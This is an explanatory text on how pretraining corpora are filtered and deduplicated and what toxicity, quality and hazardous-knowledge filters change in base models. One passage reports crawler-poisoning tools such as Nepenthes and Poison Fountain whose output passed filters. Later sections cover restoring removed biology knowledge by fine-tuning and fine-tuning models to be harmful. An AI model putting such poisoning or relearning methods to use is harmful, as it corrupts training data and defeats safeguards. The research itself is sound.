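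Meta's OPT-175B, a base model from 2022, produced toxic continuations more often than GPT-3 and Google's PaLM when all three received prompts from Gehman and colleagues' collection. Its developers suspect the cause is the unmoderated social media discussions in its training data. This is consistent with the Gopher result, because a model can be more toxic than other models without being more toxic than its own training data. However, the developers didn't compare versions of OPT trained with and without social media, so other differences between the models may also have contributed. The developers also suspect that OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 may have included safety controls, which could have made GPT-3 look less toxic than its base model.

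Gao and colleagues' 2025 experiment with web addresses doesn't show whether newer models amplify toxic text, because it compared prompts and training methods and didn't compare a model's output with its corpus. Newer corpora also contain different proportions of code and filtered web pages, so we can't use the rates for GPT-2 and Gopher to predict how often a current base model will write abuse.

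## How is a web crawl filtered, and what still gets through?

Developers discard most of a crawl before training. For OLMo 3, the Allen Institute for AI started with 252.6 billion web documents from Common Crawl. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the model's technical report, about 3.15 billion of them contributed text to the final training data. The filters mainly remove pages that are too short, garbled or repetitive, and then favour pages that resemble chosen examples. They don't check whether a page is true, so fluent spam can pass. Menus and notices can also pass if text extraction doesn't remove them.

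The table scales the figures for Dolma 3, OLMo 3's training corpus, to 1,000 crawled documents.

| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Extracted text | 1,000 |
| Blocklist of web addresses | 991 |
| Length limits | 587 |
| Limits on symbols and other non-alphabetic text | 366 |
| Limits on repetition within a document | 241 |
| Removal of boilerplate lines and lines full of numbers | 213 |
| English classifier | 188 |
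| Rules about suspicious sentences | 152 |
| Removal of duplicates | 38 |
| Selection by topic and quality | 12 |

Each document is counted only under the first step that removes it. A very short page may also be repetitive, so a different order would give different figures for each step. Newer corpora use similar steps. The pipeline for *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a Turkish model, extracted the text, checked its language, applied hand-written rules and a quality classifier, and then removed near-duplicates.

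### Extracting text from HTML

A web page arrives as HTML, which mixes the main text with menus, advertisements, hidden elements and styling instructions. An extraction program has to separate the main text from the rest. Common Crawl supplies the original HTML as well as its own plain-text version of each page.

*Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compares three widely used text extractors. jusText splits a page into blocks and keeps or discards each one based on its length, its share of links, and how many common words it contains. A menu fails these tests because it is a series of short links, while a paragraph of an article passes. jusText also discards most tables. Trafilatura has more varied rules and is designed to keep lists, tables and comments. Resiliparse uses simpler rules based on HTML tags and text patterns, and runs much faster.

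When extraction fails, a model learns that an article may begin with "Home, About, Log in" and end with a cookie notice or a list of unrelated headlines. It may then write such text itself.

Common Crawl's plain text contains a lot of leftover menus and boilerplate. C4 and the original Dolma used this text, but MoganBert-TR avoided it for that reason. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested the difference by training models in the same way on differently processed data. Extracting the text with Resiliparse or Trafilatura raised the average test score by at least 2.5 points over Common Crawl's version. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports a similar result. Common Crawl's text averaged 40.6%, and text from the three extraction programs averaged 44.0% to 44.7%.

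On *WCXB* (2026), an extraction benchmark, Resiliparse recovered 74.5% of the text snippets that belonged in the output, and Trafilatura recovered 69.5%. But Resiliparse also let through 22.8% of the boilerplate, while Trafilatura let through 6.6%. Li, Fang and colleagues chose Resiliparse for their corpus, DCLM, because it gave similar test scores and ran eight times faster. The Dolma 3 team followed them, so its later filters had more boilerplate to remove.

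The extractor also affects which pages survive filtering. Li, Gardner and colleagues ran all three extractors on the same crawled pages and then applied DCLM's filters to each set of texts. Only 39% of the pages that passed with at least one extractor passed with more than one. The filters work on the extracted text, so an extra menu or a missing table can change whether a page passes. Yet models trained on the three versions had similar scores on standard language tests. These tests are therefore a poor guide to which pages a corpus contains, and probably also to what a model will write without a prompt.

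Text is particularly difficult to extract from forum pages. *AICC* (2025) scored extracted text by its overlap with a reference version, where 1 is a perfect match. On forums and question-and-answer pages, Resiliparse scored 0.53 and Trafilatura 0.58, compared with 0.62 and 0.64 across all pages. A newer extractor based on a language model scored 0.77 on the conversational pages. Poor extraction could leave usernames and dates in the middle of a conversation, or drop the replies to a post. Without the replies, the corpus would contain even fewer answered greetings than the web does.

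Boilerplate can also survive the filters that come after extraction. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports that advertisements, navigation bars and template text remained in its data after standard filtering. The team trained a small classifier to find and delete individual lines that weren't part of the main text.

### Address blocklists and language identification

A blocklist tests only a page's web address. Dolma 3's developers removed documents whose addresses contained listed words or word fragments associated with spam or adult content, but these made up only 0.9% of the documents. A blocklist misses spam on a new domain with an ordinary name, or an abusive discussion on an otherwise harmless site. If such pages remain, the model may produce advertisements or pornographic titles. Matching fragments can also remove harmless pages. For example, "sex" would match the address of the University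 of Essex.

C4's word blocklist went further, because it applied to the text of each page. DeepMind instead used Google's SafeSearch filter for Gopher's web data. *Scaling Language Models* explains this choice by citing Dodge and colleagues (2021), who found that such word lists disproportionately removed inoffensive text associated with minority groups.

The next test identifies the language. For Dolma 3, the developers kept documents that a classifier scored at least 0.65 for English. The score applies to the whole document, so an English article with some Spanish comments can pass. A model trained on such pages may switch languages partway through a text. If the classifier mistakes a whole foreign-language page for English, the model may also produce text in a language its developers meant to exclude.

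This step removed only 2.4% of the crawled documents, probably because the rules applied earlier to Dolma 3 had already removed most of the foreign-language pages. A crawl can contain far more of them. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) extracted text from a 2025 crawl, and only about a fifth of it was in English.

### Hand-written rules

The rules DeepMind wrote for Gopher in 2021 are still used, including in the pipelines for FLUX and MoganBert-TR. They count simple features of a document and remove it if any count falls outside a set range. The table lists the rules with examples of text that each would catch.

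| A document is removed if | Example |
|---|---|
| It has fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words | A login page |
| Its average word length is below 3 or above 10 characters | Text with the spaces missing |
| It has more than one hash symbol, or more than one ellipsis, per ten words | A list of hashtags |
| More than 90% of its lines start with a bullet point | A menu |
| More than 30% of its lines end with an ellipsis | A page of article previews |
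| Fewer than 80% of its words contain a letter | A table of prices |
| It has fewer than two of the words "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with" | A list of search keywords |

Further rules limit repetition. A document fails if more than 30% of its lines are duplicates. It also fails if its most common two-word phrase accounts for more than 20% of its characters, or its most common four-word phrase for more than 16%. For longer sequences, the limit applies to all repeats combined. Repeated ten-word sequences, for example, can make up at most 10% of the characters. Together, these limits catch documents that repeat a short phrase constantly or contain a few long passages twice.

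If the repetition rules fail, more repetitive text stays in the training data. Li, Lan and colleagues found that this makes a model's output more repetitive, and the Gopher researchers suspected the same connection. The Gopher researchers also considered ranking pages by the probability an existing language model assigns them, but pointed out that repetitive text can score highly.

The developers of Dolma 3 also edited individual lines. They deleted lines that had too many digits or contained stock phrases such as "items in cart", and removed a document if too little of it remained. They then removed documents with fewer than five sentences, and documents in which at least 20% of the sentences looked suspicious, for example because they had many capitalised words. A list of stock phrases misses any wording that isn't on it, so a cookie notice with new wording can remain in the text and reappear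 in a model's output.

DeepMind tested its rules by training 1.4-billion-parameter models on 5-gigabyte samples from each stage. The rules greatly reduced the loss on three tests, and removing duplicates reduced it further. The original *Dolma* paper similarly found that the benefits of successive filters added up for a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

Rejecting whole documents also discards good text. Gowtham and colleagues compared several filtering approaches using models with 530 million parameters. Filtering only by web address and language left 42.4 billion tokens after duplicates were removed, and the model's average test score was 41.8. Standard rules for whole documents reduced the data to 23.4 billion tokens and raised the score to 44.2. The researchers' own version, which deleted more of the bad material line by line and dropped C4's word blocklist, kept 27.2 billion tokens and scored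 45.5. The researchers were testing their own product. Their version also differed from the standard rules in several ways, so the results don't show that line-by-line editing alone caused the gain.

Another way to save good text is to exempt documents with a high quality score from the hand-written rules. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) tried this on a corpus of European Portuguese and kept only 0.4% more documents, because the rules had rarely removed documents with high scores.

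### Classifiers that score quality

Hand-written rules can't distinguish a good explanation from a fluent advertisement, so many developers also train a classifier. They give it one set of texts they want more of and another set of ordinary web pages. A common program for this, fastText, learns which words and word pairs are more typical of the first set. It then gives each new page a score between 0 and 1:

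score = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here z is the overall evidence from the page's words and word pairs. It is positive if the page looks more like the chosen examples than like ordinary web pages. A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a z of −4 gives 0.018.

For DCLM, the chosen examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of artificial instructions and answers for training assistants, and from ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The threshold was 0.018112. If the score is read as a probability, a page could pass with only about a 1.8% chance of belonging with the chosen examples. Even this low threshold removes most pages, because few web pages resemble an assistant's answer. Li, Gardner and colleagues describe the standard DCLM cutoff as keeping roughly the top 11% of pages. The final DCLM corpus contains 3.8 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens in the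 original pool, or 1.6%.

The developers of Dolma 3 used the same examples and added two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat. Their classifier therefore gives high scores to pages that use words typical of chatbot conversations and simple explanations. The developers of FineWeb-Edu wanted to find educational pages instead, so they had a language model rate sample pages and trained a smaller classifier on the ratings. They kept 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024).

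None of these scores measures truth or safety, so a false medical claim written like a textbook can score higher than a correct answer full of slang. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines quality as a classifier's prediction of how useful a page is for pretraining, which is only a proxy for later test scores. If a quality classifier fails, the language model may write confident explanations with invented facts, or advertisements written as advice.

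Li, Fang and colleagues also used test results to choose a classifier. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on 280 billion tokens to compare several classifiers. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the details of the classifier. A simple classifier based on word pairs did best, and human judgements of quality helped little in finding good training data.

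Gowtham and colleagues linked filtering to the tests even more directly by combining DCLM's classifier with a second one that looks for pages similar to the training questions of nine tests. They kept a page if either classifier scored it high enough. The average result on those same nine tests rose from 45.5 to 48.2, but part of the gain may come from selecting pages that resemble the tests, and may not carry over to other uses.

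The choice of examples also determines whose writing a corpus contains. DeepMind did not use a quality classifier for Gopher because selecting pages similar to Wikipedia, or to pages linked from Reddit, could favour some groups of people and exclude certain dialects. Using chatbot answers as examples could cause a similar problem, since they contain little slang or casual conversation. A classifier trained on them may discard many pages with informal greetings, even when nothing is wrong with those pages.

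OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 accepted some lower-scoring pages at random, which preserves variety but also lets in some bad pages. In a hypothetical crawl where 90 million pages score too low, accepting one in 500 of them would add 180,000 low-scoring pages to the corpus.

In Dolma 3, the score determines how often each document appears. The developers divided the documents into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality levels, then dropped the lowest 40% of each topic and repeated the best documents up to seven times. In a test with 1-billion-parameter models, this method gave a lower prediction error than keeping only the top 5%, 10%, 30% or 50% of pages. On questions and answers, the error was 1.00 bits per byte, compared with 1.03 to 1.07 for the simple cutoffs. On code, it was 0.72, compared with 0.88 to 0.94.

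Dolma 3's developers also increased the share of topics such as science and software development. In the earlier sum over document types, repeating a document or favouring its topic increases the weight its type has before any prompt. The developers didn't adjust the shares of formats such as forum posts and advertisements, so those shares depend on the other filters.

### Two invented pages

Suppose a crawler finds this post on a gardening forum:

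"Hello everyone, I'm Marta from Leeds and I've just bought my first greenhouse. I have no idea what I'm doing. My tomatoes died last year and I think I watered them too much. Does anybody have advice for a beginner? Thanks in advance."

It also finds a page on a new website that earns a commission on shoe sales. The page has 900 words, or about 5,400 characters, and begins "Choosing the best waterproof hiking boots can be difficult, so our experts tested dozens of pairs," although nobody tested any boots. The phrase "best waterproof hiking boots" appears 20 times, in different sentences, to attract visitors from search engines.

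| Step | Forum introduction | Spam page |
|---|---|---|
| Address blocklist | Passes | Passes, because the domain is new |
| English classifier | Passes | Passes |
| At least 50 words | Fails with 43 words | Passes |
| At least two of the eight common words | Passes with "and" and "have" | Passes |
| Limit on repeated phrases | Passes | Passes |
| Quality classifier | May score low because it is informal | May score high because it explains a topic in full sentences |

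The cleanly extracted forum post fails only because it is seven words too short. If the extractor had left in the menu "Log in Register Forum home Search Mark all read", the document would have had 52 words and passed. That mistake would have kept a genuine greeting in the corpus, but with a menu attached, and a model trained on it may learn to put a menu before a greeting. The post would also pass if the extractor kept a few replies, and the corpus would then include a greeting with an answer.

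The spam page stays within the repetition limit. Its key phrase has 28 characters including spaces, so 20 uses take up 560 characters, or 10.4% of the page. The limit for a four-word phrase is 16%, so the phrase could appear 30 times and the page would still pass. The rule would catch a page made up almost entirely of the phrase, but this page surrounds it with ordinary sentences.

A quality classifier detects words typical of helpful advice but can't determine whether anyone tested the boots. Dolma 3's ranking might also help the page, because the page has to score better than 40% of other documents on its own topic, such as sport or fashion, and isn't compared with encyclopedia articles about physics. A model trained on many such pages may respond to a neutral opening with a buying guide that recommends products and describes tests that never happened.

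*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines tools that website owners use to feed worthless text to AI crawlers. One of them, Nepenthes, generates a maze of linked pages. A reconstruction of FineWeb's pipeline kept 3.0% of the archived maze pages, and the researchers found one of these pages in the released FineWeb corpus.

The filters worked much less well on faulty code. A reconstruction of the pipeline for StarCoder2, a code model, kept 93.6% of the code from another tool, Poison Fountain. An audit found defects in 66.5% of the samples it checked. The code looked normal, and the filters didn't test whether it worked. *Anti-AI in the Wild* recommends checking whether the content is correct or where it came from.

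## Does removing harmful pages change what the base model writes?

Removing toxic pages makes a base model write toxic text less often, but some prompts can still make it do so. Removing pages about a specialised subject can keep the model from learning facts that are hard to add later. Some researchers have found that filtering makes models less safe or harder to control. They mostly measured this after post-training or after steering the model's output, and the same filter can have opposite effects before and after those steps.

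How often a model writes harmful text without a prompt is a separate question from whether it can do so when prompted with, for example, an insult or a request for dangerous instructions. Whether it can recognise harmful text is a third question, which researchers test by fine-tuning the model (training it further on a narrower task) to label comments, or by training a probe on its activations.

### Filtering C4 by toxicity score

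The earliest of these experiments are partly dated because they used small models and older corpora, but they tested base models more directly than most later work. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing every document whose Perspective score exceeded a threshold. The table gives the probability that at least one of 25 short samples was toxic, the measure Gehman and colleagues had used for GPT-2.

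| Highest score allowed | Documents kept | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

These figures imply that about 0.7% of unprompted samples were toxic for the model trained on all of C4, and 0.16% for the model with the strictest filter. But the model with the strictest filter still wrote something toxic at least once in response to 41% of the toxic prompts.

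The sum over document types suggests why a prompt can undo part of the filtering. Suppose abusive threads make up 1% of a corpus and half of them open with an insult, while only 0.1% of other documents do, such as novels and news reports that quote one. About 0.6% of all documents then open with an insult, and removing every abusive thread lowers this to 0.1%. Suppose also that the prompt is itself an insult, and that abuse follows it in 80% of the abusive threads and 30% of the other documents. The chance of an abusive continuation is then 72% before the filter and 30% after it, because the model still learns how an insult continues from the novels and news reports.

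Some of the toxicity measured after filtering came from classifier errors. Human raters judged most of the strictly filtered model's highest-scoring continuations to be harmless. Of that model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay", which is known to cause false alarms. The filter may therefore have reduced real toxicity by more than the table shows.

The strictest filter also removed far more than toxic pages. It discarded 78% of C4, although only 0.6% of the documents scored 0.5 or higher for toxicity. The resulting model predicted ordinary text about as well as a model less than a third its size (417 million parameters) trained on unfiltered data. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, its accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Raters noticed little difference in how grammatical or comprehensible its writing was.

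Checking the output worked better than filtering the training data. Welbl and colleagues had the unfiltered model write up to four continuations, stopping at the first one that a second classifier labeled safe. If none was labeled safe, they kept the least toxic one. The probability of at least one toxic sample fell to 0.01 without a prompt and 0.31 after toxic prompts. However, someone who downloads the base model can leave out this check, whereas the effect of filtering the training data stays in the parameters.

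### The cost to text by and about minorities

A toxicity filter's mistakes carry over to the model trained on the filtered data. Welbl and colleagues measured the model's loss on Wikipedia sentences about different groups of people. Before filtering, the loss was almost the same for sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412). Filtering raised the loss for both, but more for sentences about women. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase afterward.

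Filtering also widened a gap in how well the model predicted different dialects. The unfiltered model already predicted tweets in African American English much less well than tweets in what the researchers call White Aligned English, with losses of 5.53 and 4.77. African American English made up only 0.07% of C4's documents. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports similar damage from other methods of reducing toxicity and traces it to biased examples in the data used to train toxicity classifiers.

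A base model with a higher loss on these texts will probably write less about some groups, or write about them less convincingly, even when the subject is harmless. But a small change in loss doesn't establish that a filter is fair. Welbl and colleagues show that an output filter that rejected every text about female actors might raise the average loss only slightly.

### Toxicity filters and quality filters

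In the next large experiment, also mainly of historical interest now, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of filter. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, they trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of C4 and the Pile. The table shows how filtering C4 for toxicity changed the results relative to a model trained on the full corpus. The toxic writing score is the average of three tests that used prompts. They measured recognition of toxic text and question answering after fine-tuning.

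| Filter | Documents kept | Toxic writing | Recognition of toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove scores above 0.95 | 97.7% | 0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Remove scores above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Remove scores above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Remove scores above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Remove scores above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
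| Remove the least toxic pages | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

Removing only the pages that the classifier was surest about had no measurable effect on toxic writing. Stricter filters had a large effect, but they discarded up to 39% of the documents, so some of the drop in question-answering performance may come from having less data. This version of C4 had not been filtered with the usual word blocklist, which may explain why a threshold of 0.5 removed many more pages than Welbl and colleagues' figures suggest.

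The quality filter was a classifier that favoured pages resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. It improved question answering but increased toxic writing by 7% to 11%. One reason may be that text can score high on quality and still be toxic. Books had some of the highest quality scores in the Pile and also the most profanity and sexual content. Toxic writing fell by 6.2% when Longpre and colleagues left books out of the Pile, and rose by 4.2% when they left out Wikipedia.

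The increase from quality filtering is less certain than the decrease from toxicity filtering. Much of the increase comes from one of the three tests, on which the unfiltered model scored 3.4 and the filtered models 3.8 to 4.3, with margins of error of 0.6 to 0.8. The toxicity comparison lists a score of 3.9 for the full C4 corpus on the same test. Longpre and colleagues also trained each version only once because of the cost. Still, their results show that a developer can't assume a quality filter will reduce abuse.

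### Removing knowledge of a dangerous subject

Abusive language uses vocabulary and grammar that occur in many kinds of document, whereas technical facts may appear in only a few. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering could keep a model from learning such facts, specifically biology related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, without any formal instruction tuning.

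The filter first searched each document for terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 specialist papers. It flagged documents containing two or more of these terms and kept the rest. The stricter version discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the main training documents. A milder version passed the flagged documents from the last training stage to a classifier, which kept those that looked harmless. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

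The test questions covered related but harmless knowledge. Many of the multiple-choice questions were easy to guess: always picking the longest answer gave 46% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version that never showed the model the choices side by side, and instead compared the probability it gave to each answer. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall noticeably.

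O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning the models on specialist text, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Filtering still limited how much the models relearned, whereas the safeguards from earlier work, which were added after pretraining, usually failed within a few hundred steps. Even 10,000 steps isn't much training in absolute terms, and the researchers acknowledge that someone who can run that many could run more. They expect collecting suitable text to be harder.

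The filtered models still answered questions about a paper well when the prompt included its abstract. Filtering had removed facts from the models' memory, but not their ability to use information in a prompt. All these tests used questions with fixed answers, so they don't measure how often the models would write about the subject in free text.

Training on false facts gave no clear advantage over filtering alone. Another language model rewrote the specialist papers with errors, and these versions were added to the last stage of training. The filtered models sometimes even scored higher afterwards.

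### Rewriting and labelling harmful pages

Developers can also rewrite harmful pages instead of removing them. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on several versions of the data. They had a language model rewrite moderately harmful pages to add context. One source page had a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, followed by a forum's notices about comments and registration. The rewritten version drops the notices and presents the subject as a dialogue, in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains the history of racism behind it.

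The researchers turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and articles that explain why the request was wrong. They also inserted a special warning token at random positions in harmful passages, so that it made up about 5% of each passage. When the model writes, a program can check how likely the token is to follow each candidate continuation. It discards the half of the candidates that the token is most likely to follow, then chooses the most likely text from the rest. The token works somewhat like the source codes in CTRL, except that the program uses it to avoid a kind of text.

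To test base models, Maini and colleagues turned harmful requests into unfinished texts. A model with standard pretraining completed 44% of them harmfully, compared with 11% for the model with the full set of changes. These results are good evidence of what a base model will write when a prompt leads it toward harm, but they don't isolate the effect of removing pages.

The researchers tested the separate steps only after instruction tuning, which included safety examples, and then fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Such fine-tuning often weakens safety training even though the problems are harmless.

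| Pretraining data | Harmful responses after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| Warning token added and used when writing | 8.4% |

Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on the safest pages did worse because it had never seen unsafe material and so hadn't learned how to respond to it. The filter also reduced the variety of the data, which could have contributed. The 43.8% was measured after two rounds of further training, so it doesn't show whether the filtered base model wrote harmful text more often than the unfiltered one.

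The timing of these changes may also matter. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied when safety data entered pretraining. When the warning token guided decoding, models were safest if the changes began at the start of pretraining, but this result also comes from models fine-tuned on mathematics.

### Adding toxic pages on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added harmful text to the training data instead of filtering it out. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, which they varied from 0% to 25% of the data. They then gave the models prompts from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100.

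| Method | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on instructions | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

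In the first row, as in the older experiments, more toxic data gave a more toxic base model. All the other rows show the reverse. For the second row, the researchers didn't train the model further and only put a request for respectful text before the prompt. A model that has seen both C4 and 4chan may be better able to tell which kind of text such a request belongs with.

Researchers can steer a model away from toxic text by finding a direction in its activations that separates toxic from harmless text, then pushing the activations towards the harmless side while the model writes. A model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues built a tiny model with 12 features and four dimensions and found that a feature overlapped less with others as its share of the training data grew. They argue that a model trained on more toxic data has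 a more distinct direction for toxicity, which can be suppressed with less damage to everything else. Results from probes modestly support this, since adding 25% 4chan data raised their average accuracy at recognising toxic text by about one percentage point.

The advantage is smaller if we also count how much steering raises the loss on ordinary web text. Strong steering raised it to 2.88 for the model trained without 4chan and to 3.23 for the model trained with it. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.85, about the same as the other model with strong steering. Compared at these settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

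The best share of 4chan data was about 10% in most of these tests. Li and colleagues warn that this number won't apply to other models, and they don't recommend training on 25% 4chan data.

### Do the experiments conflict?

Most of the apparent conflict disappears when we separate base models from models that have had further training.

| Study | Tested on the base model | Tested after further training or steering |
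|---|---|---|
| Welbl and colleagues | Toxic writing with and without prompts; recognition by a probe | Toxic writing with steering |
| Longpre and colleagues | Toxic writing after prompts | Recognition of toxicity |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Factual knowledge | Knowledge after attempts to restore it |
| Maini and colleagues | Harmful completions, for the full set of changes only | Effect of filtering alone and of each added step |
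| Li and colleagues | Toxic writing after prompts; recognition by probes | Toxic writing after steering, fine-tuning and preference training |

In all three studies of toxic text, base models trained on less toxic data produced less toxic writing, and were usually slightly worse at recognizing toxicity. Gehman and colleagues' further training of GPT-2 also suggests that less toxic data leads to less toxic writing. Only Welbl and colleagues measured writing without a prompt, which is the closest case to a base model becoming abusive for no apparent reason. None of these experiments counted spam, advertisements or conspiracy theories, so removing toxic pages may not reduce those.

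O'Brien and colleagues propose another explanation for why filtering worked so well for them. They suggest that it can durably remove precise knowledge, which comes from few documents, but not a general tendency such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. When they fine-tuned Maini and colleagues' models to be harmful, the filtered versions weren't consistently more resistant. The explanation fits the results, but no experiment has yet filtered both kinds of material from the same corpus and compared the effects using the same tests.

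Welbl and colleagues also steered their models' activations away from toxic text, using an older method, but their results disagree with those of Li and colleagues. After toxic prompts, the probability of at least one toxic sample was 0.76 for the steered model trained on all of C4 and 0.37 for the steered model with the strictest filter, so the model trained on fewer toxic pages stayed less toxic. The two studies differ in both steering method and data. C4 contains few toxic pages even before filtering, so Welbl and colleagues compared a little toxic text with almost none, while Li and colleagues compared a little with a lot. Toxic data may help steering only once a model has seen enough of it to represent toxicity clearly.

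### Remove, keep or label?

Removing harmful pages is most justified when a developer releases the base model itself. Users will sample from it without a safety prompt or steering, and anyone can fine-tune it, so safeguards added later offer limited protection. Removal also suits subjects that depend on specialised facts, where O'Brien and colleagues found that it had a lasting effect and few drawbacks.

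The case for keeping toxic text is stronger when the developer controls everything that follows pretraining. The model may recognise abuse better, which helps with moderating comments, and may be easier to train to be polite. Keeping the text also avoids discarding harmless pages by and about minorities. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) argues more broadly that, with enough computing power, models learn best from unfiltered web data. But that claim is about general performance, and a model can do well on tests while writing abuse more often.

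Labelling is meant to provide both benefits. The model still learns from harmful pages, but a program can use the label to avoid similar text. With a base model, part of the protection comes from decoding, so someone who ignores the warning token when sampling loses that part.

Developers often combine filtering with later safety training, which makes the effect of each hard to see. Reflection AI removed sensitive personal data and sexual or other unsuitable content before training Beam, then trained the model further for safety, but did not report what the filtering alone achieved. Research on image generators gives a reason to measure both stages. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a model whose training set contained no images labelled unsafe still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time. After further training on only safe images, the rate rose to 25.3%.

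## What does removing duplicates change?

Removing duplicates from a corpus makes a base model trained on it copy much less of the text. In a 2021 experiment, word-for-word copying in unprompted text fell about tenfold. But good pages often have more copies than junk, so removing every extra copy can increase junk's share of the corpus.

### Why copies matter

The training loss is an average over all the tokens in the corpus, so a passage that occurs ten times counts ten times. For passages of equal length, let cᵢ be the number of copies of passage i and ℓᵢ the model's average loss on it. The loss on the whole corpus is then

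L = Σ cᵢℓᵢ / Σ cᵢ

Some passages have a very large c. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports a 61-word passage about wedding design that occurs 61,036 times in C4. It begins "by combining fantastic ideas, interesting arrangements, and follow the current trends in the field". Predicting this passage better lowers the training loss as much as the same improvement on 61,036 passages that each occur once. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards the exact wording, including the bad grammar.

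C4's developers had already removed repeated paragraphs. The wedding passage probably survived because the text around it varied. Lee and colleagues also found many computer-generated pages based on templates, such as two advertisements that differed only in their dates, airports, countries and number of weekly flights. They used separate methods to find exact copies and near-copies.

### Finding exact copies with a suffix array

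To find exact copies, Lee and colleagues joined all the documents into one long string and built a suffix array, the same kind of sorted index that Infini-gram uses. The table lists the six suffixes of their example word, "banana", in alphabetical order.

| Suffix | Starts at letter | Opening shared with the suffix above |
|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | |
| ana | 4 | a |
| anana | 2 | ana |
| banana | 1 | none |
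| na | 5 | none |
| nana | 3 | na |

If a string occurs twice, two suffixes begin with it, and sorting places them next to each other. A program therefore only has to compare neighbours in the list, which is much faster than comparing every pair of positions. If it looks for repeats of at least three letters, it finds "ana", which starts at letters 2 and 4.

For real text, Lee and colleagues set the minimum match length at 50 tokens. Matches of fewer than 10 tokens are common in ordinary writing. The researchers inspected matches of 25 tokens, found no false alarms, and doubled that length to be safe. At this threshold, 7.18% of the tokens in C4 belonged to a repeated passage, as did 19.4% of those in RealNews, a corpus of news articles.

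This method deletes a passage from inside a document and keeps the rest. Lee and colleagues warn that it can delete the credit for a text while leaving the text, because credits often repeat across documents. The deletion also joins two passages that were originally separate. That might teach a model to change subject suddenly, but Lee and colleagues didn't measure this.

### Finding near-copies with MinHash

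A single changed word interrupts an exact match, so templated pages need a looser test. Lee and colleagues represented each document by its set of five-word sequences and compared these sets using Jaccard similarity, the number of sequences two documents share divided by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose two 100-word pages differ in one word near the middle, and no sequence repeats within a page. Each page has 96 five-word sequences, and the changed word affects five of them. The pages share 91 sequences and have 101 distinct sequences between them, so their similarity is 91/101, or 0.90. With three changed words, spaced well apart, the similarity falls to 81/111, or 0.73.

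Computing this for every pair of pages in a corpus would take far too long. MinHash finds the pairs that are probably similar:

1. It breaks each document into overlapping five-word sequences.
2. It applies 9,000 hash functions to the sequences. Each function turns a sequence into a number that looks random but is always the same for that sequence.
3. For each function, it keeps only the smallest number in the document.
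4. It divides these 9,000 numbers into 450 buckets of 20.
5. It marks two documents as a possible match if all 20 numbers agree in at least one bucket.

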